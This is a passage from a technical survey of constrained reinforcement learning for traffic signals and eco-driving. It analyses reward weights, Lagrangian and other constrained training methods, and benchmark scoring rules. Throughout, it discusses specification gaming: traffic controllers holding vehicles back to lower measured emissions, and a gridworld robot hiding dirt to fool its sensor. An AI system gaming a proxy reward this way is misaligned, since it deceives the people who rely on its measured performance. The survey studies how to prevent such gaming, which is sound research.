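The last column shows the weight per lost vehicle implied by these prices. Even at $1,000 a tonne, it is 10 kg, far above the thresholds at both intersections. Carbon would have to cost about $22,700 a tonne at A and $6,900 at B for holding to be worthwhile. A weight low enough to permit holding is therefore very hard to defend as a considered judgement about climate and convenience, and was more likely chosen because training went well.

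The same prices also justify only a short delay from eco-driving. Smoothing saves 35 g of CO2 per car, worth 0.7 cents at $200 a tonne, or 1.3 seconds of a driver's time. The fuel saved, about 0.004 gallons, is worth another 1.4 cents at an assumed $3.50 a gallon, or 2.5 seconds. If eco-driving adds more than about four seconds to a trip, a controller with these weights would reject it. A designer who thinks a longer delay is acceptable for the sake of the climate would do better to state a limit on delay than to leave that view implicit in a weight.

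### Weights in published eco-driving rewards

Published reward functions rarely include a penalty for each vehicle of lost throughput. They use a few weights on speed, stops and fuel, which researchers adjust until the policy behaves well.

Jayawardana and Wu (2022) encountered holding while designing such a reward in *Learning Eco-Driving Strategies at Signalized Intersections*. They explain that a car that stops at the start of an approach can block the vehicles behind it from entering, which lowers fuel use because few vehicles are left around the intersection. They call this behaviour locally optimal, and to discourage it they set the reward to −100 whenever any vehicle stops at the start of an approach. The full reward has four formulas for different situations and eleven hand-tuned coefficients.

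In simulation, with every car automated and 800 vehicles an hour, the policy cut CO2 by 25% and raised average speed by 20% compared with the Intelligent Driver Model. One more car got through in each green phase. The penalty seems to have worked as intended at this intersection, but it covers only one place where a car could block the road. A car that stops 50 m further on falls under a different formula, with a much smaller penalty for stopping.

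A reward like this is also hard to check by eye from its printed coefficients. When normalised fuel use $\bar f$ is above 0.01, the reward includes the term $-3\exp(1000\bar f)$, which is already about −66,000 at that threshold. If a car stops at the start of the approach, a flat −100 replaces the whole formula. As printed, then, the reward would give a policy with high fuel use a better score for blocking the road. The trained policy evidently didn't do this, so fuel use probably stayed below the threshold, or the code scaled it differently from the paper.

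For their city-scale study, Jayawardana and colleagues returned to the simpler reward, $v + \alpha\mathbb{1}[v<1] + \beta e$. They noted that limiting idling and acceleration lowers emissions but may also reduce throughput, so they trained two policies for each of 28 groups of traffic scenarios. One policy has a strong idling weight, $\alpha = 35$, and the other a weaker one, $\alpha = 10$, both with $\beta = 3$. A stopped time step cancels the speed reward from three and a half steps of driving at 10 m/s under the strong weight, and from one such step under the weak weight.

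The printed formula adds positive weights, so it would reward stopping and emitting CO2. The description makes clear that they are meant as penalties, so anyone who copies the formula has to reverse the signs. Even with the signs corrected, a car creeping at 1.1 m/s incurs no idling penalty. It takes three minutes to cover a 200 m approach and loses only the reward for speed. Jayawardana and colleagues state that they did not enforce their throughput limit in the reward. They checked it after training and rejected policies that failed, so the two weights are mainly useful for producing more than one candidate policy.

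### Weights in signal rewards

Signal controllers often combine several measures too. In *Adaptive traffic signal control optimization using a novel road partition* (2026), the reward is

$$r = -0.7\,\min\!\left(\tfrac{w}{200},1\right) + 0.2\,\min\!\left(\tfrac{v}{20},1\right) - 0.1\,\min\!\left(\tfrac{f}{100},1\right),$$

where $w$ is waiting time in seconds, $v$ is average speed in metres per second and $f$ is fuel consumption in millilitres. A second of waiting counts as much as 3.5 mL of fuel. The accompanying text, however, gives 50 mL as the scale for fuel, which would halve that figure to 1.75 mL. The real trade-off between time and fuel thus depends on a scaling constant as much as on the weights of 0.7 and 0.1.

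Because of the caps, longer waits also add nothing to the penalty once $w$ reaches 200 seconds. When traffic is already that bad, the penalty gives the controller no incentive to release vehicles, although this is when a penalty is most needed.

Mundane, Manoharan and Singh (2026), in *Momentum Based Reward Design for Low Emission Traffic Signal Control*, avoid choosing a weight for emissions. Their reward is the mean of mass times speed over the $M$ vehicles near the intersection:

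$$R = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} m_i v_i.$$

It has no term for emissions or throughput. The idea is that vehicles that keep moving emit less, and that braking a heavy vehicle wastes the most energy. The main experiment used one simulated intersection with all masses set to 1, so the reward was simply average speed. These are the average results over three training runs:

| Reward | Vehicles served | Average travel time | Total CO2 |
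|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 664 | 41.9 s | 14.3 kg |
| Reduction in waiting time | 656 | 47.8 s | 16.2 kg |
| Short queues | 654 | 49.5 s | 16.8 kg |
| Low waiting time | 381 | 22.6 s | 28.4 kg |

The momentum reward produced the highest throughput and the lowest emissions. The controller that served the fewest vehicles also emitted the most, presumably because vehicles in its long queues idled within the measured area. The experiment therefore does not show holding, and a reward based on total CO2 would not have favored the low-throughput policy.

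A penalty on travel time could have favoured the worst controller, which has the shortest average travel time, most likely because the average includes only finished trips. Suppose a designer minimises total CO2 plus a charge of $\alpha$ grams per second of travel time, added up over finished trips. Those trips take about 27,800 seconds in total under the momentum controller and only 8,600 under the worst one. Once $\alpha$ exceeds 0.73 g per second, the worst controller gets the better score despite serving 283 fewer vehicles, and raising $\alpha$ further to protect drivers would increase its lead.

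Average speed also worked fairly well at the single intersection that Schumacher and colleagues studied, but it failed at the on-ramp and in the Ingolstadt network. The momentum results therefore provide little evidence about larger networks.

For mixed traffic, Mundane and colleagues used real vehicle masses, from 200 kg for a motorcycle to 12,000 kg for a bus. At equal speeds, stopping a bus penalizes the controller as much as stopping 60 motorcycles, so the masses weight different road users by fixed amounts. Total CO2 was 12.5 kg, compared with 12.8 kg for the reward based on reductions in waiting. Both figures had standard deviations of more than 5 kg, so the difference means little.

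### A fixed penalty against cheating in a gridworld

Few experiments add a penalty for a known exploit and measure the effect on the true objective. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, does this with a simulated cleaning robot. The robot has 40 steps to clean four dirty cells on a 5 × 5 grid. It can carry dirt to a bin, one piece at a time, or hide it under a rug. A simple sensor counts the cells that don't look dirty, so the robot gets the same credit for hiding dirt, picking it up or disposing of it. The true reward counts only dirt that reaches the bin.

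Osei trained one agent on the sensor signal alone. She gave the other a penalty of 2 each time it covered dirt, and again if it was still carrying dirt at the end.

| | Sensor signal only | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Final sensor score | 23 | 23 |
| Pieces covered | 2 | 0 |
| Pieces delivered (out of 4) | 0 | 2 |
| Penalised events | 2 | 1 |

Osei's remedy is a fixed penalty, although Osei calls it constrained reinforcement learning. The multiplier stays at 2 throughout, and training enforces no limit. The problem was also unusually easy for a fixed penalty, because every trick gains exactly one point from the sensor. An immediate penalty above 1 therefore always makes covering dirt worse than leaving it alone. Traffic has no such common threshold, as intersections A and B show.

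The experiment can't show that the penalty alone caused the improvement, because the penalised agent also trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and half of each training batch came from recorded demonstrations of honest cleaning. The demonstrations were evidently essential, since in an earlier version new experience gradually overwrote them and the agent's true performance fell back towards the unpenalised agent's. A penalty can remove the gain from cheating without helping the agent find the longer route to the honest reward. This is less of an obstacle in traffic, where a designer can start training from ordinary driving, which already serves everyone.

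Osei writes that the final policy neither hid nor abandoned any dirt, but the paper's accounts include one penalised event. The agent covered nothing, so it must have ended the episode still holding dirt. Discounting may explain why, because the agent gains a point as soon as it picks up dirt but receives the penalty of 2 only at the end. With $\gamma = 0.95$, a penalty 14 steps ahead is discounted to $2\times0.95^{14}\approx0.98$, which is less than the point gained. Picking up dirt early and never delivering it can therefore still bring a net gain.

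A traffic penalty can fail in the same way if the designer charges for lost vehicles only at the end of the hour. With ten-second steps and $\gamma=0.99$, a 2 kg charge at the end counts as only 54 g at the start, well below the threshold at either intersection. Charging for each second a vehicle waits, including time spent waiting to enter the road, applies the penalty much sooner after the decision that causes it.

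## Training a controller to satisfy the constraint

With a fixed penalty, the designer has to guess a weight that is high enough at every intersection. Constrained training avoids this guesswork. Most methods adjust the weight based on the measured throughput shortfall, while others restrict the policy directly.

### The multiplier update

Lagrangian training alternates between two steps. The policy first improves on the current objective, which is emissions plus $\lambda$ kilograms of CO2 for each lost vehicle. The program then counts the vehicles served and adjusts the multiplier:

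$$\lambda_{\text{new}} = \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda_{\text{old}} + \eta\,(d - N)\bigr),$$

where $N$ is the measured throughput, $d$ the required throughput and $\eta$ the step size. Kushwaha and colleagues derive this rule as gradient descent on the dual problem. A shortfall raises the price of losing a vehicle and a surplus lowers it.

In the four-policy example, holding (900 vehicles) is the best policy when $\lambda$ is below 0.44 kg, and smoothing (1,000 vehicles) is best above that. Suppose that $\eta$ is 0.001, $d$ is 1,000, $\lambda$ starts at zero, and training always finds the best policy for the current $\lambda$. Under holding, the shortfall is 100 vehicles, so each update adds 0.1 to $\lambda$. The fifth update raises $\lambda$ from 0.4 to 0.5, which is past the threshold. The controller then switches to smoothing, the shortfall drops to zero, and $\lambda$ stays at 0.5. The designer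 doesn't need to know the threshold in advance. At intersection B from the previous section, where the threshold is 1.44 kg and holding loses 50 vehicles, the same rule passes the threshold at the 29th update.

With $d = 980$, the multiplier never settles. It rises by 0.08 per update until smoothing takes over at 0.48. Smoothing serves 20 vehicles more than required, so $\lambda$ then falls by 0.02 per update until holding becomes the best policy again. From there the same five updates repeat:

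| $\lambda$ before the update | Best policy | Vehicles served | Change in $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | Holding | 900 | +0.08 |
| 0.50 | Smoothing | 1,000 | −0.02 |
| 0.48 | Smoothing | 1,000 | −0.02 |
| 0.46 | Smoothing | 1,000 | −0.02 |
| 0.44 | Smoothing (tied) | 1,000 | −0.02 |

The controller uses smoothing in four of every five updates. Throughput averages 980 vehicles and emissions average 206.2 kg, which is the optimum for a controller that may mix policies. A smaller step size doesn't end the cycle. With $\eta = 0.0001$, $\lambda$ takes about 55 updates instead of six to reach the threshold of 0.44. It then stays closer to that value, but the policy still switches between 900 and 1,000 vehicles in the same proportion.

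### The policy that goes on the road

Training normally ends with a single policy, but here only the average over five updates solves the problem. If training stops on smoothing, the deployed controller serves everyone and emits 215 kg, whereas if it stops on holding, the controller falls 80 vehicles short every hour. The average in the training log is 980 vehicles per hour in both cases.

A designer can save the policies from a whole cycle, test them on fresh simulated hours, and deploy the one with the lowest emissions among those that meet the limit. In the example, that is the smoothing policy. This is usually better than picking a saved policy at random each hour, which would meet the limit on average but still serve only 900 vehicles in one hour out of five. Averaging the weights of the saved networks does not work as a substitute, because the resulting network may behave unlike any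 of them.

If hourly counts vary with a standard deviation of 32 vehicles, such a test needs about 160 hours of simulation to estimate the average to within five vehicles at 95% confidence. Running the status quo on the same arrivals reduces this number considerably, because most of the variation cancels out in the comparison.

Variation in arrivals also disturbs training. With $d$ fixed at 1,000, an unusually busy hour with 1,070 arrivals lowers $\lambda$ from 0.5 to 0.43, and the controller starts holding vehicles again. Setting $d$ to the number of vehicles the status quo serves with the same arrivals prevents this. But below saturation, a policy can hardly ever serve more than the status quo, so chance shortfalls raise $\lambda$ and almost nothing lowers it. Allowing a shortfall of a few vehicles lets $\lambda$ fall again.

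### Damping the oscillation

A neural network changes gradually, so the policy lags behind the multiplier. The multiplier can also react too slowly, which leaves the policy violating its constraint, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains.

A simple example reproduces the lag. Suppose the policy holds traffic in a share $h$ of hours, and each update lowers $h$ by $\lambda - 0.44$, with $h$ kept between 0 and 1. Training starts with $h = 1$ and $\lambda = 0$, and the throughput limit is 980. When $\lambda$ passes 0.44 at the sixth update, the policy still holds traffic in 96% of hours, so $\lambda$ climbs to 0.69 before the shortfall disappears. The policy then holds no traffic for about a dozen updates while $\lambda$ falls. After that, throughput keeps swinging between roughly 960 and 1,000.

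Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, point out that the plain update is what engineers call integral control, since $\lambda$ depends on the sum of all past shortfalls. They add a proportional term for the current shortfall and a derivative term for its latest change. With $e_k = d - N_k$, a basic version is

$$\lambda_k = \max\Bigl(0,\; K_I\sum_{i\le k} e_i + K_P\,e_k + K_D\,(e_k - e_{k-1})\Bigr).$$

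In the example above, keeping $K_I$ at 0.001 and adding $K_P = 0.005$ limits the peak price to 0.55. Throughput is within one vehicle of 980 by the fifteenth update and stays there. The proportional term works because it lowers the price as soon as the shortfall begins to shrink.

PID control can't help when the policy jumps from holding to smoothing. The sum of shortfalls can stay bounded only if the average shortfall is zero. Because the policy can't produce a throughput between 900 and 1,000 vehicles, it still has to use holding in one update out of five to meet that average.

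Stooke and colleagues reported the best results at the time on Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks. They also made tuning independent of the units of reward and cost. Without this, if a designer measures emissions in grams but leaves $\eta$ at 0.001, the multiplier takes 4,400 updates instead of five to reach the threshold at $d = 1{,}000$.

Later evidence is less favourable to PID. *Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference between PID and ordinary Lagrangian training, even after much tuning. In one task with a simulated car, the average safety cost during training was 13.7 with PID and 16.7 without, but 1% of episodes exceeded a cost of 83 with PID and 64 without. The paper's own method adds the remaining safety budget to the state. In traffic control, this budget would be the number of vehicles by which throughput could still fall that hour. With this method, the average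 cost fell to 0.2 and at least 99% of episodes had no cost, but the task score was slightly lower (2.81 against 2.91). The few episodes with any cost must have been severe, averaging above 20.

Researchers are still working on the oscillation. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) treats the plain and PID updates as special cases of a controller that also estimates outside disturbances, and tests it only in simulation. In *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Song and colleagues (2026) consider solving exactly for the best multiplier while the policy stays fixed. Because the objective is linear in $\lambda$, the solution is the maximum multiplier when the policy breaks the limit and zero when the policy is strictly within it. Their method changes the objective so that the multiplier responds gradually, and it met the average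 limit in all six test settings.

Another remedy adds a quadratic penalty for the shortfall to the ordinary multiplier term. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines such a penalty with a neural network that outputs a separate multiplier for each state. A similar network could output a multiplier for each intersection, replacing the millions of separate multipliers that a city-wide problem would otherwise need. But the paper warns that a multiplier network makes oscillation worse and can wrongly penalise safe states that resemble dangerous ones, so a quiet intersection might be penalised for the shortfall at a busy one.

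### Limiting each update

Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which Joshua Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, uses recent simulated traffic to estimate how a small change in the policy would affect emissions and throughput. It then takes the step with the largest predicted cut in emissions that keeps predicted throughput at or above $d$ and the new policy close to the old one. CPO doesn't carry a multiplier from one update to the next.

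For example, a policy that holds traffic in 15% of hours serves 985 vehicles on average. Suppose one update can change that share by up to 10 percentage points. Without a constraint, the share would rise to 25% and throughput would fall to 975. CPO stops at 20%, where throughput equals the limit of 980. If training starts with a policy that always holds traffic, no single update can meet the limit, so CPO makes updates solely to raise throughput and reaches 980 after eight of them.

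The predictions are approximate, but Achiam and colleagues proved a bound on how far an update can miss the limit:

$$\text{shortfall} \le \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Here $\delta$ is the permitted distance between the old and new policies, and $\varepsilon$ is the most that the new policy's choice of action in any state is expected to change the number of lost vehicles. With $\delta = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound is $1{,}400\,\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is a tenth of a vehicle, the policy could still fall 140 vehicles short out of a discounted hourly count of about 270, so the bound is far too loose to reassure a traffic engineer.

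CPO's record in experiments is also mixed. In *GUARD* (2023), a benchmark of simulated robots, Lagrangian methods were generally the safest. CPO and related methods earned nearly as much reward as unconstrained training but sacrificed safety to do so, particularly in complex tasks. In the car task from *Saute RL*, CPO's average safety cost was 16.8, compared with 19.9 for unconstrained training.

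### Approaching the limit from the safe side

Barrier methods add a term that grows without bound as the policy approaches the limit:

$$\min_\pi\; E(\pi) - \mu\log\bigl(N(\pi) - d\bigr).$$

For a policy that mixes smoothing and holding with a limit of $d = 980$ vehicles, the minimum lies $\mu/0.44$ vehicles above the limit. The policy serves about 984.5 vehicles with $\mu = 2$ kg and 980.5 with $\mu = 0.2$ kg. The designer lowers $\mu$ during training, so the policy moves towards the limit without crossing it.

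Training has to start with a policy that already meets the limit. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025) lists this among the restrictive assumptions behind methods with formal guarantees. The requirement is usually easy to meet in traffic, because a policy that copies ordinary driving already serves all 1,000 vehicles. But below saturation, $N$ cannot exceed 1,000, so if the designer sets $d$ to 1,000, $N - d$ is at most zero and the logarithm is undefined. A barrier method therefore works in this case only if the designer allows for some lost vehicles.

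### Correcting single actions

An action filter replaces any action that breaks a rule with the nearest one that doesn't. Kushwaha and colleagues list such filters among the usual ways to enforce per-step constraints.

A filter could prevent some kinds of holding. Suppose a controlled car is 60 m from the stop line and travelling at 8 m/s, with a clear road and 8 seconds of green left. If the policy brakes at 1 m/s², the car covers only 32 m and misses the green. To reach the line in time, the car can brake at no more than 0.125 m/s², so the filter applies that value instead. The calculation requires the time when the green will end, which is hard to predict if the signal adapts to traffic.

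An hourly throughput limit is much harder to enforce in this way, because no single action breaks it. Suppose 1,000 vehicles arrive evenly over an hour, 980 must get through, and the road can discharge 20 a minute. A filter that intervenes only when the limit is about to become unreachable would let the controller block the road for the first 11 minutes. The road could then discharge exactly 980 vehicles in the remaining 49 minutes. This meets the limit, but the first driver waits 11 minutes, and the slightest disruption after that would break the limit.

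A limit for every signal cycle would rule out long blockages, but random variation in arrivals could determine whether the controller met it. About 25 vehicles arrive in a 90-second cycle, with a standard deviation of about five if they arrive independently, whereas a 2% allowance is only half a vehicle.

Rewards based on travel time have a similar timing problem because they arrive only when the trip ends. Rewarding the distance covered in each step gives immediate feedback, but *Eco-driving for Electric Connected Vehicles at Signalized Intersections* (2022) points out that the distance to the intersection is fixed, so a slow car can eventually collect the same total as a fast one. The paper combines a reward at each step with another at the end of the trip.

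The methods offer different guarantees, and most of them concern averages:

| Method | During training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Lagrangian, with or without PID | None; the policy may hold traffic until the price is high enough | Average limit met if training converged and the final policy is typical of it |
| CPO | Average throughput near the limit once a feasible policy is found, within a loose bound | The same bound |
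| Barrier | Average limit met throughout if the start is feasible, steps are small and counts are accurate | Average limit met with a small margin |
| Action filter | Per-step rule met from the first episode if the filter's model is right | The same, as long as the filter stays in use |

Violations during training harm nobody if all training takes place in simulation. They matter if the controller keeps learning on a real street.

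### A budget instead of a price

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Epigraph Form Reinforcement Learning-based Safe Trajectory Tracking Control*, criticised Lagrangian training as unstable. In the version they analyse, the multiplier applies only to the amount by which a policy violates its constraint, so it can never fall. It rises until the policy meets every constraint, and each policy update grows with it. In their runs, the updates of two Lagrangian methods became erratic after safety violations.

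This criticism doesn't fully apply to the update at the beginning of this section, because a surplus of vehicles lowers that multiplier. But it does apply to a controller below saturation that has to match the status quo exactly, because such a controller almost never has a surplus.

Yang and colleagues replace the price with a budget $z$. In traffic terms, their *epigraph form* looks for the smallest emission budget at which some policy satisfies

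$$\max\{\,d - N(\pi),\; E(\pi) - z\,\} \le 0.$$

With $d = 980$ and a free choice among the four policies, a budget of 210 kg is enough, because partial holding serves 980 vehicles and emits 210 kg. At 209 kg no policy qualifies, because partial holding is 1 kg over budget, smoothing is 6 kg over, and holding is 80 vehicles short. The method can therefore select partial holding, which a weighted sum of emissions and throughput can't do at any weight. The method's formula takes the larger of two terms instead of their sum, so a large emission saving can't make up for a shortfall in vehicles served.

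The paper applies the idea to a single self-driving car that has to follow a planned path without hitting anything or leaving the road. The policy receives the budget as an input, which shrinks as tracking errors accumulate. While the car drives, the method searches at every time step for the smallest budget that a trained network predicts to be safe.

The researchers tested the epigraph controller with a real car in a partly simulated environment, in six lane-changing, overtaking and intersection scenarios. It stayed safe in all six. A Lagrangian version of PPO, a widely used training algorithm, was safe in two, and a Lagrangian version of DDPG, another algorithm, was safe in four. Each method had one training seed and one trial per scenario, so the gap could be partly luck.

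None of this work tested throughput. The car's safety constraint applies to the worst moment of a trip, but throughput is a total over an hour, so a traffic version would again need its state to include the time left in the hour and the number of vehicles counted so far.

### What signal controllers have constrained

Several research groups have trained traffic signals under constraints on quantities other than throughput. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Fair and Environmentally Efficient Traffic Signal Controllers* (Haydari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) introduced FAirLight, which constrains CO2 emissions and the length of green phases. Its reward penalises delays and stops.

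Haydari (2024), in *Towards Efficient and Secure Intelligent Transportation Services*, gives the details. The emission limit is an average constraint with a Lagrange multiplier. It requires emissions to stay 10% below the amount that a regression predicts from the number of vehicles on the road. The limit on green phases is a peak constraint. No direction should have green for more than 45 seconds, and training penalises anything above 35 seconds to leave a margin. (The thesis swaps the labels "peak" and "average" in places.)

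Haydari tested the controller in a traffic simulator on one invented intersection and on a network of 16 intersections with recorded traffic from Hangzhou, China. The table shows the Hangzhou results, averaged over the last 100 one-hour episodes. "Unconstrained" is the same learning method without the two constraints.

| Controller | Travel time | CO2 (litres, as reported) | Green-time violations | Emission violations |
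|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-time signals | 549 s | 195.8 | – | 572 |
| Unconstrained | 342 s | 131.4 | 1,266 | 1,116 |
| FAirLight | 338 s | 125.2 | 277 | 1,084 |

The constraints cut green-time violations by 78% and emissions by 4.7%, but reduced emission violations by only 3%. The emission limit also seems to be a poor test of low emissions, since fixed-time signals broke it about half as often as FAirLight while emitting 56% more CO2. This is probably because the limit rises with the number of vehicles on the road, and a queue contains many vehicles that each emit little per second. Holding traffic would therefore help a controller satisfy this constraint.

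Something like this happened early in training at the single intersection. Haydari reports that emissions in the first 100 episodes looked good mainly because traffic was stuck on one approach, and idling vehicles emit less. The thesis doesn't show that the emission constraint caused the blockage, and the reward for short delays discouraged it. But judging those episodes by emissions alone would have favored a signal that kept one approach waiting. The results table doesn't include the number of vehicles served, so we can't tell from it whether the final controller let everyone through.

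*A Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Approach to Autonomous Traffic Signal Control* reports throughput. Its algorithm, MAPPO-LCE, trains one agent per intersection under limits on how long a light stays green (GreenTime), how often the controller skips a phase (PhaseSkip) and how often it skips an individual light (GreenSkip). A separate network learns to predict violations, and the algorithm uses its predictions to adjust the multiplier. The paper compares MAPPO-LCE with MAPPO, IPPO and QTRAN, which deduct the same violations from the reward at a fixed weight.

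The experiments used an hour of recorded traffic from Hangzhou (16 intersections, 2,983 vehicles), Jinan (12 intersections, 6,295 vehicles) and New York (48 intersections, 2,824 vehicles). Averaged over all nine combinations of city and constraint, MAPPO-LCE earned 10 to 13% more reward than each competitor, and it usually had the fewest violations. Throughput was less consistent. The table shows the difference from IPPO, the strongest competitor on this measure:

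| Constraint | Hangzhou | Jinan | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| GreenTime | −5.9% | +10.5% | +7.4% |
| PhaseSkip | −5.4% | +11.3% | +18.9% |
| GreenSkip | −13.7% | +0.5% | +15.6% |
| All three together | −0.7% | +2.7% | −8.7% |

In Hangzhou, MAPPO-LCE earned more reward than IPPO under every constraint but got fewer vehicles to their destinations. Limits on signal timing therefore cannot replace a limit on throughput, even when the training method enforces them well.

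MAPPO-LCE's gains over the other competitors are weaker evidence than they seem. In New York under PhaseSkip, it served 78% more vehicles than MAPPO. The simulation had only 2,824 vehicles, so MAPPO can have served at most about 1,585, which makes it a weak baseline. The results also don't isolate the benefit of an adjustable multiplier over a fixed weight, because IPPO and QTRAN differ from MAPPO-LCE in other ways. The multiplier responds to violations averaged over all intersections, so it can't correct them at a particular one, as the paper acknowledges.

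*Multimodal Traffic Signal Control via Constrained Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, Nousch and colleagues, TU Dresden, 2024) constrains emergency braking at a simulated intersection with trams, buses and cars. A violation occurs when the light turns yellow and a vehicle within 40 m of the stop line brakes as hard as it can. The controller estimates future reward and future violations separately, then picks the phase with the highest reward minus $\lambda$ times the violations. The reward favours short delays for public transport passengers and penalises having more incoming than outgoing vehicles.

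In ten simulated hours with 100 random demand patterns, the controller caused 48 emergency stops. A version that instead blocked forbidden actions caused 76. The paper misstates this difference of 28 as 22. Zhou and colleagues suggest that blocking actions works poorly when several rules apply at once. Their own controller never learned to avoid all emergency braking, and its performance fluctuated considerably in heavy traffic.

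A follow-up article from Dresden, *Constrained traffic signal control under competing public transport priority requests* (2025), adds minimum and maximum green times and a limit on skipped phases. The controller produced shorter queues and public transport delays than the alternatives at one simulated intersection. Throughput is part of the reward, so the controller can still reduce throughput if this shortens passenger delay enough.

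*Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a language model to judge signal control by whether it reduces environmental impact while "preserving or only marginally reducing throughput", and trains a controller on those judgements. This wording comes closest to a throughput constraint, but the study doesn't use one, and its method doesn't define "marginally" or check it against a vehicle count. The controller did better than controllers trained on throughput or emissions alone, but not as well as one trained on a hand-tuned weighted sum of the two.

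### Eco-driving

A literature search found no eco-driving controller from 2025 or 2026 trained under a limit on throughput or travel time, though one may exist. Published eco-driving work uses constraints mainly to prevent collisions. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning-Based Eco-Driving Control for Mixed Traffic Flows With Disturbances* (2024), the policy chooses an action to save energy, and a model-based controller then adjusts it to keep a safe distance from the car ahead. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Method for Urban Eco-Driving* also uses a filter instead of large safety penalties, which tend to produce overcautious driving that wastes energy and slows traffic.

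Jayawardana and Wu add travel time to fuel use in the objective and also set a maximum headway between a controlled car and the one ahead. They don't present this limit as a restriction on holding, but it could act as one, since a car that hung back on an open road would eventually exceed it. The limit has no effect on a car with nobody in front, which is the one best placed to block everyone else.

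## Setting emission benefits to zero when throughput falls

Eco-driving researchers have mostly dealt with lost throughput after training, when they score a policy. In *IntersectionZoo*, Jayawardana and colleagues use a *zeroing rule*, which counts a policy's emission benefit at an intersection as zero if the policy reduces throughput there. In the four-policy example, smoothing keeps its 14% saving, while partial holding and holding score zero instead of 16% and 31.6%.

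The rule turns the per-scenario throughput constraint, which IntersectionZoo's *Introduction to Eco-driving* also sets out, into a way of scoring.

*PriEco-DRL* (2026) reports the kind of saving that such a rule should reject. It trains the driving of electric buses together with signals that give buses priority. When the researchers removed the reward terms for efficient travel, total energy use fell, but only because the policy drove too slowly. Delays to cars and buses rose sharply, and more vehicles accumulated in the network. A throughput count would probably have shown the problem, since those vehicles hadn't left the network.

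The rule is also only as strict as its baseline. *PriEco-DRL* leaves fixed-time signals out of its comparison of bus energy use because they caused gridlock. If those signals were the baseline, almost any policy could match their throughput and keep its full emission benefit.

### The benchmark and its results

*IntersectionZoo* covers ten US cities, from Salt Lake City with 282 signalised intersections to Los Angeles with 4,276. Each of the 16,334 intersections has 80 scenarios, which combine four seasons, peak and off-peak hours, combustion or electric engines, and five shares of controlled vehicles. In total, there are about 1.3 million scenarios.

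The benchmark tests whether one policy can work at many different intersections. Jayawardana and colleagues compared the training algorithms PPO, DDPG, MAPPO and GCRL. MAPPO is a version of PPO in which a shared network evaluates the vehicles' joint state during training, and GCRL uses a graph network to model cooperation between vehicles. The team trained and tested policies in Salt Lake City and Atlanta, in summer weather, with a third of the vehicles under control.

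All four algorithms failed on many of the roads leading into the intersections, although DDPG failed least often. PPO and DDPG policies trained in Salt Lake City also did poorly in Atlanta. In another test, the researchers withheld certain combinations of road features during training, such as three lanes with one signal phase and 400 to 500 vehicles an hour. The policies had been trained on each feature separately, but ordinary driving still outperformed them in almost every case.

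The benchmark's published version also summarises the results as one percentage, the *effective emission benefit*. This metric sums emissions over all approaches, using status quo emissions wherever the policy lowers throughput or raises emissions. The table also includes GLOSA (green light optimised speed advisory), a rule in commercial use that lets a car glide towards a red light, and MADDPG, which is DDPG with a shared network like MAPPO's.

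| Method, from best to worst in Atlanta | Salt Lake City | Atlanta |
|---|---|---|
| MADDPG | 0% | 4.47% |
| DDPG | 2.95% | 2.84% |
| GLOSA | 0.95% | 2.30% |
| MAPPO | 0.61% | 1.11% |
| PPO | 0.05% | 0.47% |
| GCRL | 0% | 0% |

DDPG was the only learned method to beat GLOSA in both cities. MADDPG had the highest score in Atlanta but achieved nothing in Salt Lake City.

The smallest positive scores mean little, because this measure can't fall below zero. Suppose a policy drives exactly as people do, but random differences between simulations give its measured emissions at each approach an error with a standard deviation of 2%. Half of these errors look like savings, and those savings average 1.6%. If half of the approaches with apparent savings also pass the throughput check by chance, the policy scores about 0.4% without reducing emissions. PPO's result in Atlanta is barely higher than that.

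### What a bar at 0% can mean

Jayawardana and colleagues also plot the emission benefit at every approach in histograms, which have a tall bar at 0%. They attribute these bars only "in part" to the zeroing rule. According to IntersectionZoo's *Benchmarking*, the failures at 0% include approaches with higher emissions, lower throughput or both. An approach can also land there because eco-driving made no difference. The results before zeroing would help to separate these causes:

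| Cause | Throughput before zeroing | Emissions before zeroing |
|---|---|---|
| Holding | Clearly lower | Lower |
| Poor driving | Clearly lower | Higher |
| Sound policy that failed by chance | Slightly lower | Lower |
| No effect, for example on a very short approach | About the same | About the same |

A designer needs to know which of these happened, because holding vehicles back calls for a better constraint in training, while a chance failure calls for more simulation runs. On a very short approach, there may be no emissions to save. The histogram alone doesn't distinguish these cases, so a study that applies the rule should also publish the original changes in throughput and emissions.

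Setting the benefit to zero can even improve a bad policy's score. If a policy raises emissions by 10% and also loses vehicles, the rule as first written changes its score from −10% to 0%. A policy that raises emissions by 10% without losing vehicles still scores −10%, although it does less harm. The effective emission benefit avoids this reversal by scoring both policies as zero, but this hides the harm done by both.

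The result also depends on whether the rule applies to whole intersections or individual approaches. Suppose the northern approach to an intersection loses ten vehicles and the southern approach gains ten. The intersection as a whole passes because its total throughput has not fallen, but checking each approach separately sets the northern approach's benefit to zero. The published score uses this stricter check.

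### Selecting policies in the city-scale study

In their city-scale study, Jayawardana and colleagues used the same idea to choose between two policies in each scenario. They had trained one policy with a stronger idling penalty and one with a weaker penalty for each of 28 groups of scenarios, which differ in the share of controlled vehicles, the number of lanes and the number of signal phases. At low shares of controlled vehicles, the policy with the weaker penalty drove more like a human, so it can replace the other policy where avoiding stops reduces throughput too much.

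After training, the researchers simulated the candidate policies in each scenario and gave each a cost:

$$g(\pi,\phi) = \begin{cases} f(\pi,\phi) & \text{if } \pi \text{ meets all three network constraints in scenario } \phi,\\ M & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

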